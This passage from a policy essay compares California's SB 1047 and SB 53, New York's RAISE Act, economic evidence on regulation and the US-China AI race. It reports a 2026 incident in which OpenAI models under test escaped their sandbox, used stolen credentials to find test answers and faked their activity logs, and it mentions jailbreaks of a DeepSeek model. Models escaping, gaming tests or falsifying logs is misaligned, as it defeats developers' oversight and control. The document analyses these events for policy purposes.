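In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he thought the bill's size thresholds could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

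These objections conflict, because the state should regulate more developers if small models are dangerous but fewer if the bill threatened innovation. Wiener made a similar complaint in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Newsom's point about risky settings applies well to a model that helps a bank refuse loans, because the harm depends on how the bank uses it. It applies less well to a model that escapes during testing or is stolen, since the harm can happen before any customer has chosen a use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also published an argument that regulating uses can burden innovation as much as regulating models, and often more.

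Business groups cared more about growth. The head of CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of AI innovation at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

### What the later laws kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's published safety plan, incident reports and some whistleblower protections, but dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement, the duties of cloud companies and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. An earlier draft of SB 53 had required audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. Lawmakers removed the audits and raised the threshold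 to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the company writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue.

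The whistleblower protection shrank too. SB 1047 would have protected a developer's employees generally, along with some contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident has to rely on older labor law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrower coverage to late amendments.

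New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

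The amendments removed the ban and adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York went further than California in one respect, by giving a new state office the power to write more rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
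|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Release with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
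| Maximum fine | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The first test of SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to judge, and the evidence so far comes mainly from one case. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not have to tell the state. The company had been testing how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a flaw in OpenAI's network, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to the test.

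SB 53 requires a report when someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model or its weights, or when a catastrophic risk leads to harm. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A report is also due when a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The deception rule comes closest to describing the attack, because investigators found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. California's Office of Emergency Services still told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

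Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill covered any case in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, with no exception for tests. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not make mass casualties more likely. The report due within 72 hours would have come after the attack. The yearly audits might have helped more, if an auditor had noticed the poor monitoring beforehand.

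At the August hearing, assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell. Supporters of the law can answer that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Evidence from the summer's incidents did become public, but mostly because companies and their victims chose to publish it.

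By November Newsom was supporting much of what he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended state safety standards, outside testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed a power that SB 1047 had not contained, to limit recursive self-improvement.

There is no sign that SB 53 slowed the industry. Anthropic made its record share sale while the law was in force. But this is weak evidence that stricter rules wouldn't slow it either, because SB 53 requires little that large developers had not already promised to do. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves room to experiment.

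### The argument from innovation

People can take the dangers of AI seriously and still think that rules like those in SB 1047 would do more harm than good. Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, so it is hardest for new companies to bear. Some founders will therefore never start a company, and nobody will see the products they would have made.

When a rule prevents an innovation, society loses more than the founders do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. At that rate, a rule that stops a company from earning $10 million on a new product costs society about $450 million. Because most of the benefit goes to others, companies have too little reason to innovate even without regulation.

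Rules may also affect companies they exempt. Many start-ups build on free models from large developers. SB 1047 would have required those developers to consider what other people might do with a retrained copy, if the retraining was cheap enough. A developer that could face a huge fine for a stranger's changes would be safest keeping its model private, and start-ups would then have to pay for access.

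Delay can also kill people. If a medical model would save 20,000 lives a year, holding it back six months for a safety review would result in about 10,000 preventable deaths. Officials have a strong incentive to be too cautious, because the families of those people would never know that the review made a difference, whereas everyone would know the name of a company whose model caused 10,000 deaths.

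These arguments are stronger against some rules than others. SB 1047 had no waiting period, so it would have delayed a useful model only if the developer needed more time for tests or safeguards, or hesitated for fear of a lawsuit, whereas a licensing requirement could delay every model it covered. The concern about open models is stronger, because SB 1047 could have discouraged their release even though no start-up would have had to comply with it. However, this would have affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and people could have kept using the many smaller ones.

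### What compliance would cost one developer

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what complying with SB 1047 would have cost. Estimates for a federal reporting rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for developers of advanced models, offer a starting point. The department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided those hours among 15 companies, which comes to 333 hours each, or $33,500 at about $100 an hour for a lawyer. Industry groups called the department's estimate much too low, and one technology executive thought a company might pay as much as $815,500 a year.

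Complying with SB 1047 would have cost a developer more than filing quarterly reports. A deliberately high guess is $20 million a year: $10 million for 25 extra employees at $400,000 each, $5 million for an audit and $5 million for tests. The table compares these costs with three yearly training budgets.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Frontier developer, $500 million | Company just above the SB 1047 threshold, $100 million | Start-up, $5 million |
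|---|---|---|---|
| $33,500 (official hours for the reporting rule) | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| $815,500 (high outside estimate for the same rule) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 16% |
| $20 million (high guess for SB 1047) | 4% | 20% | 400% |

SB 1047 would have spared the start-up in the last column, because the bill exempted any model that cost $5 million to train. The middle column is more troubling for the bill's supporters, because a new company that had raised just enough money to compete would have paid a fifth of its training budget. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by giving companies with little revenue far fewer duties, however large their models are.

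A delay could cost the frontier developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $6 billion a year, releasing it a month late would cost $500 million in sales, or 25 times the $20 million. Opponents of strict rules should therefore worry most about rules that can delay a release, which are also the rules that could stop a dangerous model.

### Europe's data protection law

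The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, limits how organizations collect and use personal data. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) compared how investment in young technology companies changed in Europe and the United States after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in Europe fell by about 18 percent and the average deal size by about 40 percent.

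Comparing Europe with the United States removes the effect of anything that influenced investors equally in both places, but not the effect of a shock that hit only Europe. The study also covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce the law.

For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the law, and the number of new apps fell by half. Losing an app that nobody used does little harm, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit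 to users fell by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

Both studies are good evidence that a rule with fixed costs can drive out small companies. But the GDPR applies to nearly any business that handles Europeans' data, including an app developer working alone, while SB 1047 and SB 53 concern a handful of very rich companies. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to broad AI rules, such as California's requirements for businesses that use automated decisions. Using the state's own figures, Rinehart estimated that those requirements would cost between $18 billion and $28 billion over ten years.

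### French companies with 49 employees

A threshold that protects small companies can also discourage them from growing. In France, many labor rules apply once a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2021) used tax records and patents to study companies near that threshold. They found that the share of companies that patented anything dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

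Companies that choose to stay small may be less inventive anyway, which could also explain this drop. So Aghion and colleagues also studied what happened when demand for a company's exports suddenly rose. Most companies responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. A successful invention would have pushed them over it. In the economists' model, the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and lowered economy-wide innovation by about 5.4 percent. Almost all of the loss was in small improvements, since companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for a large breakthrough.

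AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under one. The incentive is weaker than in France if the rewards of a better model are large, because a company that expects to earn billions from its next model won't give it up to save $20 million. The effect should be strongest for a developer that is well behind the leaders and has little to gain from a slightly larger model. Aghion and colleagues also measured only the cost of the labor rules, not how much workers gained from them.

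### Nuclear power and aviation

Opponents of strict AI rules often point to nuclear power. American regulators added many safety requirements in the 1970s, and more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Builders sometimes had to change half-finished plants. Construction became much slower and more expensive, utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, and the industry almost stopped building.

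Regulation was only part of the cause. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made long projects expensive, and utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants. The cost of the reactor containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because productivity at construction sites fell.

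Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016). Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. South Korea regulated its reactors too, so safety rules don't inevitably make a technology unaffordable.

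Giving up nuclear power also led to deaths. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated which power plants ran more because Germany closed reactors after 2011. Much of the replacement power came from coal, and they attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the added air pollution. This is a measured example of people dying because a government restricted a useful technology, but closing working plants by political decision goes well beyond requiring them to be safe.

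Commercial aviation is the usual counterexample. In the United States, a company can't sell a new type of airliner until the government has certified its design, and pilots, mechanics and airlines need approval too. Air travel still grew, from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to more than 4 billion in 2019, according to World Bank figures. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold drop.

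Strict rules clearly did not prevent this growth, and they may have helped by making people willing to fly. Nobody can say how much they helped, because no comparable industry grew up without them. Engines and navigation also improved, tickets became cheaper, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. By contrast, American manufacturers' shipments of small private planes fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to about 930 in 1994. Many in the industry blamed lawsuits over old aircraft, and in 1994 Congress limited manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old. Shipments then partly recovered. Open-ended liability may therefore do more damage than a demanding standard that a company can meet once and for all.

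Frontier AI resembles aviation because one approved design can serve millions of people, so testing it costs little per user. A nuclear plant, by contrast, serves one region, and each American plant was largely a separate project. But an airliner's design changes slowly and engineers know how to test a wing, while AI developers release new models every few months and nobody has a reliable test for whether a highly capable model will stay under control. A regulator would have to keep changing its requirements as the science improved, and changing requirements were one reason American reactors became so expensive.

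Aviation rules also improved through accidents, as investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules for every airline. Even so, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the government had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. AI regulators can learn the same way from break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, provided that companies have to report them, but they could not learn from an accident that killed everyone.

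## 2025: governments put growth and competition with China first

Five weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Donald Trump won the American presidential election. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about it and share the results of its safety tests. It did not let the government block a model.

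Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to find and undo any measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The new order mentions safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order.

On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. American politicians who already worried about Chinese AI could now cite a specific product.

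### Vance in Paris and the Action Plan

In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain had called the first of these meetings, in 2023, a safety summit. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also raised the risk of regulatory capture, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration was not binding, so the American refusal mattered mainly as a sign that the government no longer wanted to lead international work on AI safety.

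In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan had more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and help for companies exporting American AI. Federal agencies funding AI were to consider whether a state's rules might make the money less effective. But the administration had turned against binding rules for developers more than against safety research, and the plan also called for research on how to understand and control AI models, government tests of the most capable models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

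### The attempt to stop state laws

With no federal law on frontier AI, the states were the main source of binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters argued that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules for one product, and that the confusion would help China. Opponents pointed out that Congress had written no national rules to replace the state ones, so there might be no rules for ten years.

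The Senate tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, and Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate did on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium had clearly failed. Still, Republican governors and state attorneys general had campaigned against it, so people who wanted strict AI rules were not solely responsible for its defeat.

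Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 11 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He also requested a proposal for a federal law that would override state laws but spare some, such as those protecting children.

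Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so a president can't do it by order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1 as planned. The order mainly gave states reason to expect lawsuits and lost grants if they went further.

### Europe delays part of its AI Act

The European Union had gone further than any American state. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for risky uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

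European leaders were worried about growth too. In the week of Vance's speech, the European Commission said it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission proposed a shorter one in November. The rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, would apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would apply from August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on these dates in May 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

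The delay did not affect the rules for the most capable models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Europe therefore gave up less protection against a catastrophe than the headlines about a retreat suggested. The delay does postpone protection for people who are wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm.

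### The argument from China

American opponents of strict rules relied more and more on competition with China. Their argument has three premises:

1. China will keep developing more capable AI whatever the United States does.
2. The American lead is short, so even a modest delay could lose it.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra risk of moving fast.

If all three claims are true, the United States should reject rules that would significantly slow its companies, even if AI might cause a catastrophe. A person can accept one or two of the claims and still want such rules.

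Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for staying ahead of China in detail. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work for them. An army could also put a new ability to use within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It competes with Chinese companies and would profit from restrictions on them, but the dangers it describes would be the same if it didn't.

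### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at about four to eight months. That November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

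Descriptions of America's AI lead over China differ widely. Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) reported that April on a Stanford study, whose figures included scores on a public leaderboard, where a small difference can still take months to close. In June Trump said that "we're beating China by a lot", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

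The evidence supports a US lead over China of only roughly half a year. But Trump's confidence that the United States is far ahead is hard to reconcile with the case against safety rules, because a country with a large lead can accept some delay.

### Chips, smuggling and rented computers

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on its roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from chip sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the data centre has about as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about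 14 times as much.

The estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. A single site also doesn't show a country's total compute, and Wang put the American total at about seven times China's.

American export controls explain much of the difference, because they block China from getting the best chips and the machines that make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and each of its chips is also less powerful. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

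Money is another limit for China. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to figures published by Brookings. China does have plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen thought this could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Cheap power makes up for inefficient chips but doesn't solve a chip shortage.

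Chinese companies also get access to American chips in other ways. Anthropic says federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the export law covered selling a chip, not renting time on it from abroad.

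Renting compute abroad matters more to China than any single Chinese data centre. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, put the compute China gets through foreign cloud services at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026, about 12 times what Horinger has, and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November 2026, the United States issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described simultaneous American moves that month against smuggling, renting and copying, and put the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. It is too early to tell how well the new rules work.

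The American government has not always protected its lead over China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was much better than the chips it could sell there before. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of these chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Defenders say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. But a government that allows them has a weak case for arguing that delaying its own companies for a month of safety tests would give up too much of that lead.

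American chip exports to other countries can also help China. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) warned that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Anyone can download many of those models and run them on American chips.

### Copying ties China's pace to America's

Chinese companies stay close with so little compute partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The weaker developer doesn't have to repeat all the research that produced the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fake accounts to collect such answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that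 one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

People usually cite distillation as a reason to protect American models, but it also weakens the case against slowing down. If Chinese companies learn from American models, they will have less to learn from when American progress slows. The AI Futures Project estimated that if American companies stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, not four to eight months. Those figures imply that without new American models to copy, China would progress at between a third and two thirds of its recent pace.

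Suppose the United States is six months ahead and cuts its pace by half. If China keeps its full pace, it catches up in 12 months. If China's pace also falls by half because it has less to copy, the gap doesn't close. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it. Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, and a long American pause would give them time to rely on those.

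### Whether China would slow down

Some evidence suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools, rather than pursue AGI. But he added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have also said they want to build AGI.

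China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Since August 2023, companies that offer text or image generators to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their systems. Since September 2025, they have also had to label what AI produces. These rules mostly cover what the public sees and exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not apply to a model that escaped during training.

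Chinese companies also publish less about safety. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A company can test privately, so the lack of publications is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek result.

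At a meeting in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments confirming this. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

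A warning channel does not slow anyone down, and it helps only after something has gone wrong. But China agreed to one while the United States was tightening its chip rules, so rivalry does not rule out cooperation on safety. No one knows whether China would accept limits on its own models, because the American government has not offered to accept the same ones.

### Is losing the lead worse than a catastrophe?

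People on both sides usually leave out the comparison they are making. It can be written with the enmity *e* from the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Give a value of 1 to a future in which the United States leads and AI stays under control, a value of 0 to a catastrophe, and a value of 1 − *e* to a future in which China leads and AI stays under control. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe at full speed and *b* the smaller chance at a slower pace. Slowing down also adds a chance *c* that China takes the lead. If the United States would otherwise keep its lead, slowing down is better when

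(1 − *b*) × (1 − *ce*) > 1 − *a*

Suppose slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent but adds a 15 percent chance of losing the lead to China. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would destroy half the value of the future (*e* = 0.5) should slow down, because that raises the future's expected value from 0.8 to about 0.83 (0.9 × 0.925). Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as extinction (*e* = 1) should not, because slowing down would lower the expected value to about 0.77 (0.9 × 0.85).

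How dangerous people think AI is matters even more, so two people who fear the Chinese government equally can reach opposite conclusions about regulation. In an example from the AI Futures Project, careful regulation reduces the chance that AI permanently takes control from 75 to 40 percent. Full speed is then better only if *ce* is above 58 percent, so a Chinese lead would have to be both likely and terrible. For someone who thinks regulation would cut the risk from 2 to 1 percent, full speed is better if *ce* is above 1 percent.

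The formula leaves out two things. If Chinese developers are less careful, a Chinese lead also makes a catastrophe more likely, which is a reason not to slow down. But developing AI at full speed doesn't guarantee that the United States stays ahead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If China can steal a model soon after an American company builds it, racing mostly makes both countries' AI more dangerous sooner. Slowing development while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

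### A lead is only useful if someone spends it

Many people who worry about catastrophe also want the United States to stay ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for extending the American lead to gain more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate.

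This is a good argument for having a lead, but the extra time only helps if someone uses it for safety. A country that is a year ahead and keeps moving at full speed takes the same risks as one that is a week ahead. In the future that Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which means nobody is using it to slow down.

American companies can't easily use the national lead over China for safety work on their own, because a company that used six months of it would fall behind its American rivals long before China caught up. Only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could make them all use the time together. The China argument therefore justifies limiting how long safety rules delay progress, but it doesn't justify having no rules. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could slow down for up to about a year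 and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

A year might still achieve little because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The AI Futures Project would prefer a deal with China, because a deal could gain years instead of months. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group wanted both countries to pause frontier research together temporarily.

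### A call to prohibit superintelligence

As governments moved toward growth, some of their critics asked for more than they had in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The proposed prohibition had a narrower target than the pause but no fixed end date.

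The signatories were unusually varied. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Pope on AI. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, this one did not have the support of the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but signing this statement would have meant agreeing to give up one of their goals.

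Supporters see the conditions as ordinary caution. Companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and superintelligence could do far more harm than a drug. Supporters also say that most of the benefits people want from AI, such as new medicines, could come from weaker or more specialized systems.

Critics object that the first condition may be impossible to meet. Scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying something close to it, and a strict prohibition would stop anyone from building that. A partial answer is that researchers can learn a lot from weaker models, and that if they still can't agree, that is a good reason not to go ahead. Enforcement is a harder problem. Superintelligence is defined by what a model can do, and a developer may not know that until after training. A law would have to limit something easier to measure, such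 as compute, and would then also stop some harmless models. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition in China or any other country. Trump signed his order against state AI laws seven weeks after the statement appeared.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected both the race to superintelligence and the call to prohibit it. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

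Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people change how they work to use them. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Organizations are also slow to trust AI where mistakes can kill people, such as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to notice problems and respond.

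They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may be very good at solving problems and still have no access to money, weapons or other computers. People can control it by limiting what it may do, watching it and keeping the ability to shut it off, much as they control other powerful machines. On this view, controlling AI would become a large part of many people's jobs.

Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, so that society can absorb and repair harm whatever its cause. A request for a polite email doesn't show whether the sender is a thief, so email filters and bank checks may stop fraud better than limits on the model that writes it. They support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power, and a weakness in one approved model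 would affect everyone who relied on it at once.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the advocates of resilience. After Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Resilience requires defenders to use dangerous abilities to make themselves safer, as they did here, but they had that chance because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else for two months.

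Adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's figures, reported that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that trying a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a company around it.

A more serious problem is that an AI company can use its models in its own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or anyone else to adopt them. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The attack also fits the view that ordinary precautions matter most, since the models got out through a flaw in OpenAI's network and employees had already warned about poor monitoring. But if recursive self-improvement is fast, the slow spread of technology through society may not give much warning. Narayanan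 and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would be fast, because researchers also need experiments and experience from the real world.

### Accountability now

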